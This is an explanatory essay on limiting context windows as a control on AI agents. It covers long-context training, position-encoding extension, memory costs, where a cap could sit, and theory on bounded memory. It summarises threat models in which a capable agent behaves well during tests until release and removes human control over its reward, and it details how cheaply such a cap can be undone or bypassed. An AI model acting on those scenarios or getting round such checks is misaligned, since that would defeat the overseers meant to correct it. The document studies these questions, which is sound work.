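# Limiting context length to restrain AI agents without weakening reasoning

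## What a context window is and why one might limit it

A large language model generates text by repeatedly computing which fragment is likely to come next and adding one. These fragments, called tokens, average about three quarters of an English word. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can attend to at once, including the developer's instructions, the user's question, any attached documents and everything the model has written so far. Text outside the window can affect the next token only through what the model learned in training.

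Context windows of 8,000 or 16,000 tokens were normal a few years ago. Windows of 200,000 are now common, and several models reach a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words. A context cap would limit the window, or the training that teaches a model to use a long one, to restrict AI agents to short tasks while keeping the model good at reasoning and science. Whether it could do that depends on what fills the window in each kind of work.

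### Three jobs, one window

Attention is the mechanism that relates tokens to one another. Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, states that n tokens have n² pairwise relationships, so 1,000 tokens make a million pairs and 200,000 make 40 billion. Anthropic also reports that every model's recall gets gradually less accurate as the window fills. A model's effective context length, the length up to which it uses its context reliably, is therefore often shorter than the advertised window.

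A model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it writes, so writing more tokens before answering helps it on hard problems. This intermediate reasoning, called the chain of thought, goes into the same context window as everything else and can be far longer than the question and answer combined.

Anthropic defines an agent as a language model "autonomously using tools in a loop". The software around the model, called the harness, sends it a task and a list of tools, such as a web search or a command line. When the model writes a request to use a tool, the harness carries out the request, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. This repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or something stops it. Each turn adds a request and a result, so the context grows for as long as the agent works.

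The number of tokens in a context window does not show whether a model is working as an agent. Three different jobs could each nearly fill a window of 200,000 tokens, using round numbers for illustration. The first is to prove a theorem. The statement takes 500 tokens, and the model writes 190,000 tokens of attempts, dead ends and checks before a final proof of 5,000. The second is to answer a question about a 300-page report. At 450 words a page, the report takes up about 180,000 tokens, all of them in the window before the model writes anything. The third, the only one that uses an agent, is to fix a faulty program. Instructions and tool descriptions take 10,000 tokens, and the model then makes 200 tool calls, such as opening a file or running a test. Each call adds about 900 tokens of request, result and brief reasoning, which brings the total to 190,000.

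A token limit also doesn't set a fixed limit on how long an agent can work, because the number of tokens used depends on how the work is recorded. The research group Epoch AI estimates that a million tokens cover at most half an hour of computer work recorded as screenshots, and that ten million cover about six hours. If text and audio were enough to record the work, some 40 million tokens might cover several months.

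### Why some researchers want the reasoning without the agent

The argument for restraining agents in particular is about their incentives. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a 2024 policy article in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues start from reinforcement learning, the training method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. If a very capable system aims to maximise its reward and people can withhold that reward, the system has a reason to remove their control if it ever gets the chance. The same reasoning applies to any system that plans for a distant goal, because human interference is an obstacle to most distant goals. Tests are unlikely to expose this tendency in a sufficiently capable system, so Cohen and colleagues propose banning developers from building sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents".

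Michael Cohen explained on the Center for AI Policy Podcast in 2024 that an agent that recognises a test, and knows that only agents that pass get released, should behave well until release. Years of successful tests on weaker agents would then be no evidence about the first agent able to recognise them as tests. Cohen's alternative is a "boxed" and "myopic" system. It works with one person in a sealed room and gets reward only for what happens during the session, which ends before the door opens. Such a system might understand the outside world very well, but it would have nothing to gain there. Cohen conceded that it would be awkward to use for work that needs constant contact with the economy.

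The horizon in this argument is how far ahead the system's goal extends, which is separate from the size of its context window. A model with a tiny window could still rank plans by their effects ten years out, and the boxed system could have a million-token window even though its goal covers nothing past the door. A context cap would not change the goal, but would be meant to remove the system's means of pursuing it for long.

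An overlapping group has gone further. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) sketch Scientist AI, a system that would reason without acting. Its world model would generate theories that could explain the data, and its inference machine would estimate the probability of an answer by weighing all the plausible theories. In research, the system would suggest which experiment would best separate the rival theories, and people would run it. Bengio and colleagues hold that dangerous agency requires intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goals, and that removing any one of these should deal with most of the risk of losing control. Scientist AI would keep all its intelligence but have no goals and almost no ability to act. It is only a research plan so far. They say that its inference methods have worked only on small, specialised theories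 and that nobody has yet shown how to scale them up.

Bengio and colleagues list ensuring that an agent can plan only over a short horizon among the simpler ways to make it safer, which is close to the aim of a context cap. Scientist AI itself must keep no memory between queries, since a lasting goal needs a lasting state to be stored in. But that rule doesn't limit the length of a single query, so Scientist AI could take in a whole library at once if it retained nothing afterwards. A context cap does nearly the opposite, because it allows the agent's loop but limits how much each pass through the loop can hold.

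The idea of limiting what an AI system can use is older than today's language models. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argued that advanced AI could take the form of many separate services. The discussion forum LessWrong defines such a service as one that delivers "bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time". Drexler saw the boundary of each system as the natural place for control. A system cannot perform a task that depends on information it lacks, nor can it pass that information on. Because digital memory is a distinct physical component, engineers can also separate performing one task from learning that accumulates across tasks. A context cap is a crude control of this kind because it limits how much information crosses the boundary but does not select which information does.

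### The objection that tools become agents

For years, critics have responded to all such proposals by saying that people will turn the tools into agents anyway. Gwern Branwen makes this argument at length in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool is a system like Google Maps, which works out the best route and shows it to the driver, whereas an agent would also drive the car.

Branwen's first argument is economic. If a human who approves each decision accounts for half the delay in a trading system, better software can at most double the system's speed. As the AI improves, the human holds the system back more. In chess played by teams of humans and programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, Branwen writes, human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided who won.

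The second argument is that agents will also be more intelligent than tools. Given enough data to learn when acting is useless, an agent can do whatever a tool does by declining to act. It can also choose which data to study, how long to compute and when to consult an outside source. This is a weaker objection to limiting long tasks than it seems, because Branwen counts many things as actions, including a network's choice of which part of its input to process. In that sense, a chain of thought is already full of actions. Cohen is worried about actions in the outside world, pursued over a long time. A restriction could in principle limit those without limiting the internal ones.

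The economic argument has held up better. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that labs are trying to make their AIs agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. Anthropic's guide supports this, since it gives advice on keeping agents working continuously for hours on tasks such as moving a large codebase to another system.

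Drexler replies that customers, companies and armies want tasks done, and that a collection of services can do them without including an open-ended, self-modifying agent. His view allows for agents with bounded jobs, so a coding agent sent to fix one program is not a counterexample. But there is no clear point at which a long bounded task becomes open-ended.

Bengio and colleagues accept that competition between companies and between countries favours more autonomous AIs, and they see global coordination as the only way out. They hope coordination will get easier once there is a safer way to obtain most of the benefits. They also accept that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next, carrying out the answers and feeding back what happened. As safeguards, they propose laws and a second copy of the system that would block answers that look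 too dangerous. Both safeguards are external to the model, whereas a developer considering a context cap is asking whether the model itself could be made to work poorly in such a loop.

### The nearest published proposals

The closest published proposal to a context cap is in *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025), which proposes limiting the number of consecutive actions an agent may take before a human steps in. Regulators would raise the limit gradually, allowing sequences of T actions once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk. Osogami suggests counting only actions with tangible effects, such as calls to outside software, not the individual tokens of a model's reasoning.

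Under this rule, the program repair described above counts as 200 actions, while the proof and the report count as about one each, for delivering the answer. In principle, that makes the limit far more selective than one on tokens. But something has to keep the count, and whoever controls the harness can reset it. Osogami admits having no solution for agents that happen to work together without a common controller.

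Osogami also considers limiting the computation an agent uses while running, but rejects this partly because an agent can store the results of one run and use them in the next, so nobody can say where one run ends. The same objection applies just as strongly to a context cap.

A few writers treat the length of the window as a safety matter, though not because it affects how long an agent can work. *Context Length Is a Security Boundary, Not Just a Cost Line* (2026), a post on the engineering blog tianpan.co, warns that a developer's safety instructions sit at the top of the context and lose influence as more text follows them. The news outlet DIGIT has reported that a shorter window would stop one form of misuse but sacrifice the benefits of long inputs. Nobody appears to have published a numerical cap on context length as a way to restrain agents, and little has been written for or against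 the option. Most of the evidence on it comes from people trying to make context longer or cheaper.

### What a cap would have to achieve

If reasoning and agency both need long context, the value of a context limit depends on its selectivity, meaning how much more it reduces agents' performance than performance on the work it is meant to spare. Let R(L) be a model's score on reasoning and scientific work with a window of L tokens, as a share of its score with the full window, and let A(L) be the same share for long agent tasks. A useful cap needs some L at which R(L) is still close to 1 and A(L) is far below it. If the two curves fall together, the cap just makes the model worse at both kinds of work.

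The three jobs give no reason to expect a shorter context window to restrain agents more than it weakens reasoning. With a window of 50,000 tokens instead of 200,000, the proof attempt runs out of room about a quarter of the way through, the report has to be split into at least four pieces, and the agent fills its window after about 44 tool calls instead of 200. The limit could still restrain agents more if most of the work we want to preserve needs much less context than most long agent tasks do. It could also do the opposite and weaken reasoning more. Much of an agent's context is old tool output, and Anthropic asks why an agent would need to see a raw result again once it is deep in the history. The half-repaired program is saved on disk, and the agent can replace the rest of its context with a summary and continue, a technique known as compaction, whereas a half-finished proof may exist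 only in the window.

A workable cap would have to pass four tests.

1. It spares the wanted work. With the cap in place, the model should solve about as many hard problems and handle long documents about as well as the same model without it. Cohen accepts that a rule against long-term planning agents would catch some harmless systems. A cap that failed this test would be worse, since it would burden everyone who uses the model.

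2. It shortens agents' tasks. The thing to measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes at a stated success rate. A lower score on tasks of ten minutes would say little about tasks of ten hours.

3. It is hard to get round. The cap has to hold when the person running the agent adds summaries, files or several cooperating models, all of which are ordinary engineering.

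4. It lasts. Someone with a copy of the model may train it further, new techniques may stretch a short window, and a competitor may sell the same model without the limit. The developer who set the cap will also feel the commercial pressure that Branwen describes.

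## How long-context ability is trained, and where a limit could be placed

A large language model has a short context window for most of its training. Long-context training comes near the end and uses a small share of the data, so a developer could easily leave it out. Somebody else could also add it back, and how hard that would be depends on where the developer placed the limit.

### Windows in late 2026

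The leading closed models have context windows of about a million tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a benchmarking firm's page, lists a million for the model Anthropic released in November 2026. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, a software directory entry, lists 1,050,000 for the model OpenAI released the same month. Up to 922,000 of those tokens can be input, and a single answer can be up to 128,000 tokens long.

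Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, have caught up with closed models in context length. Both models in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) take a million tokens, as does the model in *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026). The larger models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at a university in Abu Dhabi, take 524,288 tokens (512K). The Chinese company MiniMax launched its M4 model with a million-token window in early December, according to TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026).

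The longest context claimed recently is four million tokens, in Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026). The company reports that the model scored 92.6% at that length on RULER, a set of artificial tasks that test how well a model uses long text.

### Short texts first, long ones last

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token in trillions of tokens of text, which the developer cuts into sequences of fixed length. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its open models, explains that these sequences start short because attention takes much more compute on long ones. A 128K sequence has 256 times as many pairs of tokens for attention to process as an 8K one.

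Meta first pretrained its largest Llama 3 model on sequences of 8K tokens, then lengthened them to 128K in six stages that used about 800 billion training tokens in total. It moved to the next length only when the model had fully recovered its scores on short texts and could find a single planted fact anywhere in a text of the current length.

The recipe has changed surprisingly little since. *K2-Horizon* gives this schedule for its largest model, which has 375 billion parameters:

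| Stage | Sequence length | RoPE base | Steps | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 8K | 500,000 | 450,000 | 15.1 trillion |
| Extension 1 | 32K | 1 million | 32,500 | 1.09 trillion |
| Extension 2 | 128K | 10 million | 15,000 | 0.50 trillion |
| Extension 3 | 512K | 10 million | 3,500 | 0.12 trillion |
| Extension 4 | 512K | 10 million | 6,000 | 0.20 trillion |

Training at context lengths beyond 32K took less than 5% of the tokens. DeepSeek-V4 followed a similar path, from 4K through 16K and 64K to a million. Its successor, described in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), starts at 64K and switches to a million after 34 trillion of 45 trillion tokens, so almost a quarter of its pretraining happens at full length. Starting with short contexts saves money, and DeepSeek needs to do this less now that it has made attention cheaper.

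Training on longer sequences is of little use unless later parts of the text depend on earlier ones. In the extension stage described in *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), three quarters of the text ran to between 16K and 32K tokens, and the rest to between 4K and 16K. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) also describes inserting questions and answers into long documents, so that the model had to look back a long way to predict them. Most of the Apertus data still came from the ordinary mix. This was sensible because extension can weaken mathematics, coding and reasoning, as *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) warns. That report describes a second stage added to recover these abilities.

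A context cap would remove some of the training that makes models good at reasoning, because the extension stage now teaches much more than length. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes training on 1.2 trillion tokens at 32K, with a very high share of long chains of thought in the mix. The developers of Solar Open 2 added reasoning and agent data to the 0.9 trillion tokens used to extend its context to a million tokens. The K2 Team included records of agents at work from the start of extension. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), agent data rose from 1.5% of the mix at the 16K stage to 3.3% at 256K.

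Supervised fine-tuning follows pretraining and teaches the model to imitate example answers. Some developers include long examples at this stage so that the model doesn't lose what it has just learned, as in *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026). Long examples may not be essential, because Xu, Ping and colleagues (2025), in *From 128K to 4M*, fine-tuned their UltraLong models only on examples shorter than 8K tokens, and the models still did well on tests of long documents.

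Reinforcement learning comes last, with a program or another model scoring each attempt at a task. The maximum length matters here too, because the system cuts off any chain of thought or agent run that exceeds it. DeepSeek found that raising this maximum to a million tokens kept improving results on extremely long command-line tasks. This is some of the most direct evidence that long-context training makes agents better at long tasks. Small models may benefit less. The K2 Team found that extensive training on long tasks made theirs prone to repeating themselves in loops, so it added a short corrective stage.

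### Stretching the positions

Attention needs a signal of where each token stands, since it would otherwise barely register word order. Most current models use rotary position embeddings, or RoPE. To decide how much an earlier token matters, the model compares a list of d numbers for the current token, the query, with a similar list for the earlier one, the key. RoPE groups each list into pairs and turns every pair like the hand of a clock. At position m, pair j has turned through the angle

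m · θⱼ, where θⱼ = b^(−2j/d) and j runs from 0 to d/2 − 1.

The constant b is the base, originally 10,000. Because query and key both turn, their comparison depends only on how far apart the two tokens are. Pair j completes a full turn every

λⱼ = 2π · b^(2j/d) tokens.

With d = 128 and the original base, the fastest hand completes a turn about every six tokens and the slowest about every 54,000. Meta's first LLaMA models were trained with a window of 2,048 tokens, over which the slowest hand covers less than a twentieth of its circle. Well beyond that length, the slow hands point in directions that never occurred in training.

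The result is a collapse in the model's ability to predict text, which *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation* (Chen, Wong and colleagues, 2023) measured by perplexity (lower is better). LLaMA's smallest version had a perplexity of 7.2 at 2,048 tokens and over 1,000 at 4,096. The model could no longer use even evidence a hundred tokens back. An unmodified RoPE model therefore already has a fairly firm context cap, which three methods remove by changing its rotation angles.

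Position interpolation squeezes the new positions into the old range. To stretch a window from L to L′ tokens, it replaces position m with

m · L/L′.

Rescaling positions to extend a model's context from 2,048 to 32,768 tokens turns position 32,000 into position 2,000, which is within the range the model was trained on. But neighbouring tokens are then only a sixteenth of a position apart, which makes the order of nearby words harder to distinguish.

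Raising the base avoids most of that blurring, because it hardly changes the fast hands and slows the slow ones a lot. If s = L′/L is the stretch, the base that slows the slowest hand by exactly s is

b′ = b · s^(d/(d−2)).

For a sixteenfold extension of the context window with d = 128, the base rises from 10,000 to about 167,000. In practice, developers choose the base by experiment. The K2 Team raised it from 500,000 to 10 million in its 32-billion-parameter model, which slows the slowest rotation in the position encoding about nineteenfold, while the window grows 64-fold. The model has to learn to handle the remaining difference through training at each new length.

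Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, treat the hands separately. Fast hands tell the model the order of nearby tokens, so YaRN leaves them alone. Hands that never completed a turn in training get the full interpolation, and those in between get a blend:

θⱼ′ = (1 − γ) · θⱼ/s + γ · θⱼ.

γ depends on L/λⱼ, the number of turns a hand makes within the original window. For Llama models, γ is 0 below one turn, 1 above 32 turns, and rises linearly in between. With an original window of 4,096 tokens, hands that complete a turn in under 128 tokens keep their speed. YaRN also divides the attention scores by a number t, where √(1/t) = 0.1 · ln(s) + 1. For a sixteenfold stretch, this multiplies the scores by about 1.63, which sharpens the model's focus among the larger number of tokens.

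All three methods change a few constants and add nothing to the model. A short burst of training then lets it adapt.

### What it costs to add long context later

Chen and colleagues tested fine-tuning on longer text without changing the angles. After more than 10,000 steps, the effective window had grown only from 2,048 to 2,560 tokens. With interpolation, 1,000 steps were enough to reach 32,768. Later extensions have also needed little training, including one in *ArchSpace* (2026), a project that compares model designs. The first, second and fourth token counts below either come directly from the developers or are the product of steps, sequences per step and sequence length.

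| Source | Window before and after | Training | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 2K to 32K | 1,000 steps on 128 A100 processors | about 4.2 billion |
| Peng and colleagues | 4K to 128K | 600 steps | about 2.5 billion |
| Xu and colleagues | 128K to 1 million | 5 hours on 256 H100 processors | 1 billion |
| *ArchSpace* | 8K to 64K | about 2,500 steps | 10 billion |

Some of these models handled longer text than they were trained on. Peng and colleagues trained on sequences of up to 64K tokens, and their model worked at 128K. They also describe a version of YaRN that adjusts the angles as the text grows and more than doubles a model's context window without further training. The survey *Thus Spake Long-Context Large Language Model* (2025) describes a related method, LongRoPE, that reached two million tokens after training at 256K.

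The UltraLong figures are the most worrying for anyone relying on a cap. The million-token version took about 1,400 processor-hours, including half an hour of fine-tuning. At an illustrative $3 per processor-hour, that comes to around $4,000, and the four-million-token version would cost around $10,000. The extended models also did about as well as the model they started from on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, averaging between 60.95 and 62.47 against its 61.45.

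Extending a model's context probably takes more resources than these experiments suggest. UltraLong has only eight billion parameters, and Meta had already trained it to 128K. Two earlier extensions of Llama models, which Xu and colleagues tested for comparison, averaged only 37 and 41 on the same standard tests, so a careless extension can badly damage a model. The *ArchSpace* model could accept 64K tokens but didn't use them well, scoring just 57 on RULER at that length even after its developers had searched for the best settings. The experiments also tested mainly text prediction, retrieval and questions about documents, and success on those doesn't guarantee success on long agent tasks.

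Developers who want long context to work well train on far more tokens. Apertus 1.5 used 50 to 63 billion tokens in each of four phases, Phoenix-VL used 250 billion in all, and the K2 Team used about 820 billion beyond 32K. Some of that training teaches other skills. Still, the gap between one billion tokens and several hundred billion suggests that a cap placed in training would do more to keep hobbyists from getting a good long-context model than a bad one. It would not stop a well-funded company from getting either.

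### The falling cost of memory

Running a model at long context used to be expensive enough to act as an unofficial cap. As it generates text, the model stores the keys and values for every earlier token, because recomputing them each time would be wasteful. A value is the information a token passes on when attention selects it. This store is the KV cache, and in the conventional design its size is

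bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number.

For each token, the key-value cache stores one key and one value per key-value head in every layer. A model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2 bytes per number needs 327,680 bytes per token. At 131,072 tokens, the cache takes about 43 GB for a single conversation. The largest K2-Horizon model has 61 layers and otherwise the same dimensions, so its cache takes about 131 GB at 512K tokens if it also uses 2 bytes per number. That would nearly fill one of the 141 GB processors the K2 Team trained it on, before counting the model itself.

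Developers have tried to reduce every term in the formula. Sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some of the earlier ones, is an older idea, but the version DeepSeek introduced in 2025 uses a small component that needs little computation to score all the earlier tokens, then gives full attention only to the best matches. This saves computation more than memory, since any stored token might be needed later. DeepSeek-V4 also compresses the cache, with some layers merging the entries for every 4 tokens into one and others merging every 128. At a million tokens, its cache is about 2% of the size of a conventional one with 8 key-value heads.

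DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also shares entries between layers and stores them as 4-bit numbers. It needs 890 bytes per token, plus a small fixed amount for the most recent text, so the conversation that took 43 GB now takes about 117 MB. Computation has fallen too, and going from 4K to a million tokens of context raises the work for each new token by only a quarter.

Linear attention goes further by replacing the growing cache with a fixed-size summary that the model updates at every token. Memory use then stops growing with length, but the model can no longer look up every earlier token exactly. Several recent models therefore use linear attention in some layers and keep the growing cache in the others. If 60 of the 80 layers in the example used linear attention, the growing part of the cache would fall to 81,920 bytes per token.

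All of this work was meant to make agents cheaper to run, but it has much the same effect as work designed to defeat a context cap.

### Four places for a limit

The obvious place to set a limit is the extension stage. A developer who stopped K2-Horizon's schedule after the first extension would have a 32K model. The K2 Team already does something like this with its smallest version, which stops at 128K to fit in a phone's memory. But the limit would affect all long tasks equally, including reasoning. A 60,000-token chain of thought doesn't fit in a 32K window, and the developer would have to move the reasoning data now used in the later stages elsewhere in training. Yang and colleagues have also found that long-context ability itself helps models reason.

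Anyone with the weights could reverse this limit at the prices above, and a developer might do so by accident. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes an 8K model that was given 100 billion tokens of general training at 256K, without the usual extension stage. At lengths up to 128K, it scored within about five points of a model that had the extension stage on RULER, though it trailed by 14 points at 256K. A developer who wants to skip long-context training therefore also has to limit the sequence length in every later stage.

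Restricting the data could be more selective. The developer could keep long papers and proofs but remove long records of agents at work, which make up only a few percent of a mix like ZGCM-1's. The model would then have a long window but little practice at using it to manage a task with hundreds of steps. However, a model that has learned to use long documents and to carry out short agent tasks may combine the two skills without being trained to. If it doesn't, this limit would be harder to undo than a short window, because training on long books wouldn't be enough. Removing it would also require long agent tasks with reliable scoring and somewhere to run them. DeepSeek's training required millions of simultaneous sandboxes, the isolated environments in which agents can act safely, though a smaller effort might restore much of the skill.

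A developer could also build the limit into the architecture. Some early models looked up each position in a learned table, and a table with 2,048 rows has no entry for the 2,049th token. A stricter design would use only sliding-window attention, in which each layer sees a fixed number of recent tokens. Information can still travel beyond one window by passing from layer to layer. With 40 layers and 128-token windows, the dimensions of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's sliding windows, it could travel at most about 5,120 tokens. The model would lose anything older unless it had copied it forward in its own writing.

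A limit built into the model's attention would be the hardest to remove, but it would also do the most damage. Partway through a long proof, the model would lose access to the theorem, and it could never compare two distant pages of a report. To remove the limit, someone with the weights would have to install a different kind of attention and retrain the model. That is possible in principle. DeepSeek switched V4-Flash from full to sparse attention after its first trillion tokens, and Solar Open 2 started with parts from an older model, though it then needed about 12 trillion tokens of training. The developer would also have to choose the limit before pretraining and could not easily correct it later.

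The remaining option is to train a full-length model and cap requests when serving it. Providers already do this. OpenAI, for example, limits GPT-6.2 Astra to 128,000 tokens per answer. It also doubles the input price and raises the output price by half once a request passes 272,000 input tokens. A serving cap leaves the model unchanged, can differ between customers, and takes minutes to adjust. The developer can lift it just as quickly, perhaps under commercial pressure. Customers can't lift it as long as the weights stay private, but anyone running an open-weight model could change the cap in a settings file.

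Serving is also the only place where a developer could easily set separate limits for input and output. Suppose a provider accepted 50,000 tokens of input but allowed 200,000 of output. The theorem from the earlier example would still fit, since its statement takes 500 tokens and nearly everything else is output. The agent repairing a program sends its whole history back as input on every turn, so it would hit the limit after about 44 tool calls. The 300-page report would not fit either, which is a serious loss for scientific work. The limit also restrains the agent only if its harness keeps sending the whole history, and the harness can send less.

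## What a fixed window limits in principle: working memory, not the number of steps

If a harness sends the model less than the full history, a context cap limits only how much text the model can process at once, not how long the agent can work. Computer scientists call these two quantities space and time. Space is the most memory a computation uses at any moment, and time is the number of steps it takes.

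Adding a million numbers takes about a million steps but very little memory, because you only have to remember the running total. If no number has more than six digits, the total never has more than twelve. If someone instead reads you the same numbers once and then asks whether any of them came up twice, the number of steps is similar, but you have to remember almost everything you heard.

### The window as a tape

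Computer scientists usually measure time and space with a Turing machine, an imaginary computer with a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a fixed table of rules. For an input of length n, its time t(n) is the number of steps it takes and its space s(n) is the number of cells it uses.

The transformer is the type of neural network behind most language models. Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, proved that its context window plays the same role as the tape. Let SPACE[s(n)] be the yes-or-no problems that a Turing machine can solve with a number of cells at most proportional to s(n). Let WINDOW[s(n)] be those that a transformer of fixed size can solve with a window of at most that order, writing as long a chain of thought as it likes. Then, whenever s(n) is at least n,

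WINDOW[s(n)] = SPACE[s(n)].

The window in this theorem slides, so once it is full, each new token replaces the oldest. This makes half of the proof easy, because a Turing machine can imitate the transformer by keeping the latest s(n) tokens on its tape, computing the next one, adding it and deleting the oldest.

For the other half, Li and Wang used a Post machine, which has a queue instead of a tape. At each step it takes a symbol from the front and adds one at the back. A queue can replace a tape because the machine can keep moving symbols from front to back until the one it needs reaches the front. A sliding window already behaves like a queue. Every token records one symbol and the machine's current state. Attention reads the symbol from the oldest token and the state from the newest, and the rest of the network applies the rule and writes the next token. A single layer with one attention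 head is enough.

The rotation is slow because one step of the Turing machine can take as many tokens as the window holds, so the whole chain of thought may reach the order of t(n) · s(n) tokens. In a follow-up, *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (2025), Li and Wang cut the slowdown per step from s(n) to s(n)^c, where c shrinks as the model gets more attention heads and layers. With 6,000 heads in total and a two-tape machine, c is 0.002. Ignoring a constant factor, a million-token window then slows the computation by less than 3%.

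If a Turing machine uses a thousand cells of its tape, a transformer can simulate it with a window of the order of a thousand tokens, however many steps the computation takes. Earlier proofs had suggested that the window must grow with the number of steps. In those proofs, the transformer wrote a token for every step and looked back through all of them to find what it last wrote in a given cell, so a million-step computation needed a window of at least a million tokens. The proofs were correct, but they showed only that such a window is sufficient.

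A computation can need far more steps than memory. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing crates around a warehouse, recording where the crates are takes little memory, but most computer scientists believe that the number of steps needed to solve the hardest puzzles grows exponentially with the puzzle's size. Li and Wang also cite a 2025 result by Ryan Williams, who showed that any computation of t steps can be redone with memory on the order of √(t log t). A trillion steps would need about six million cells, again ignoring constants, though redoing the computation this way may take far longer.

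### One model, one window

The theorem lets the window grow with the input, but a deployed model has a single maximum window length. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, argue that results of this kind describe a family of models, one for each input length. To process input longer than its window, a deployed model needs a context manager, the part of the harness that decides which tokens enter the window at each step. They found that, for a fixed model, the choice of context manager largely determines what the whole system can compute.

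| What the context manager does | Memory available to the system |
|---|---|
| Replaces earlier text with a summary | Constant |
| Keeps the text outside and appends one token per step | Proportional to the input |
| Keeps the text outside and appends up to two tokens per step | Unlimited |
| Lets the model run programs or read and write an outside memory | Unlimited |

A system that relies on summaries reads until its window is nearly full, compresses what it has, and reads on. Whatever it retains must fit in the window, so it is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of possible states. Such a machine can tell whether a text of any length contains an even number of commas. But it can't tell whether two arbitrarily long texts are identical, because it would need a different state for each possible first text, and there are more possible texts than states. For similar reasons,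 it can't recognise palindromes or check binary addition when the inputs can be arbitrarily long.

The appending scheme is a Post machine with its queue stored outside the window. The context manager gives the model the front of a long sequence, appends the model's output to the back and drops the first token. Cui and colleagues show that, with this scheme, a suitable transformer with a two-token window can compute anything a Turing machine can compute with memory proportional to the length of its input.

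This scheme comes from Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini's *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024). They also let the model write two tokens at a time, so the queue can grow without limit and the system becomes Turing-complete, meaning it can compute anything a computer can. They tested this on an existing model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, by writing one prompt that made it apply all 2,027 rules of a universal computer correctly.

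If the context manager can run Python programs, the system is Turing-complete however weak the model is, because Python is Turing-complete on its own. Most agents that write software have such a tool, so in principle no context cap limits what they can compute.

### Erasing along the way

Summaries are the weakest method in the table, but they still go a long way. Yang, Srebro and colleagues (2025), in *PENCIL*, trained models to mark where a line of thought begins, where its answer begins and where the answer ends. When the end marker appears, the software deletes the thought and keeps the answer:

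context + thought + answer → context + answer.

Thoughts can be nested, and each is erased once it has produced its answer. Yang and colleagues proved that, with this erasing, a computation with T steps and S space needs only on the order of T tokens in total and S tokens of context. A model that summarised after every token would spend most of its time rewriting summaries, so in the proof the model waits to summarise and erase until the text is about twice as long as the summary would be.

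If the window can grow polynomially with the input length, a model that can erase text from it can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory. With the same window, ordinary chain of thought can solve only problems in P, the class solvable in polynomial time. Nearly everyone in the field believes that PSPACE is larger than P, but nobody has proved it.

The experiments fit the theory. On ten-variable logical formulas with "for all" and "there exists" conditions, erasing cut the longest sequence from 151,661 tokens to 649. On Einstein's puzzle, where the task is to work out which of five neighbours owns the fish, a model with 25 million parameters and a 2,048-token window was right 97% of the time with erasing and 25% without.

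Real models round their numbers to 16 bits or fewer, and their attention spreads over many tokens instead of picking out exactly the right one. In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) proved that the result holds under both conditions, which answers the objection that the earlier proofs assume unrealistically precise arithmetic. The context still grows with space and the number of tokens with time, provided the model's depth and width grow with the logarithm of the space.

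They then trained small transformers to solve Sudokus by trial and backtracking, with a summary after every 512 tokens of work. The largest model trained only on puzzles that take up to 4,096 tokens, but it solved 92 of the 100 hardest test puzzles, which take one to nine million tokens each. This worked because a hard Sudoku needs more steps than an easy one but no more memory.

However, erasing can make reasoning much slower. When several lines of reasoning lead to the same sub-problem, a model that has deleted the answer has to work it out again, and in the worst case the repetitions grow exponentially. In *Reasoning with Context Management and External Memory*, Sung, Hartmann and Zhou (2026) removed the repetition by letting the model store answers outside its window. They tested this on knapsack problems, which ask for the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Storage added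 a few tokens on small problems, but beyond about seven items it saved tokens, and the savings grew with the number of items. Without such a store, a context cap could make a task impractically slow even though it remained possible in principle.

A model can also do better than summarising, without a general-purpose tool, by calling fresh copies of itself. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) proved this in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, along with the result that no method confined to a single sequence beats summarising. The parent's context is stored while the copy works in its own window and returns only an answer. With windows of the order of S tokens, such a system can carry out any computation of up to about 2^S steps, including some that need far more than S tokens of memory in total. A context cap doesn't restrict the stored contexts, but it does restrict the input, because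 each copy must still have in its window whatever part of the input its sub-problem depends on.

### How much fits in constant space

"Constant space" sounds like a severe restriction, but the constant is huge. Suppose a developer caps the window at 8,192 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000. The number of different texts the window could hold is

100,000^8,192 = 10^40,960.

The number is finite, so the impossibility results above still apply. But a system could in theory take 10^40,960 steps before it had to repeat itself, so the number of steps is not limited in practice. A laptop is also a finite automaton, and its inability to recognise palindromes of every length is not a practical concern.

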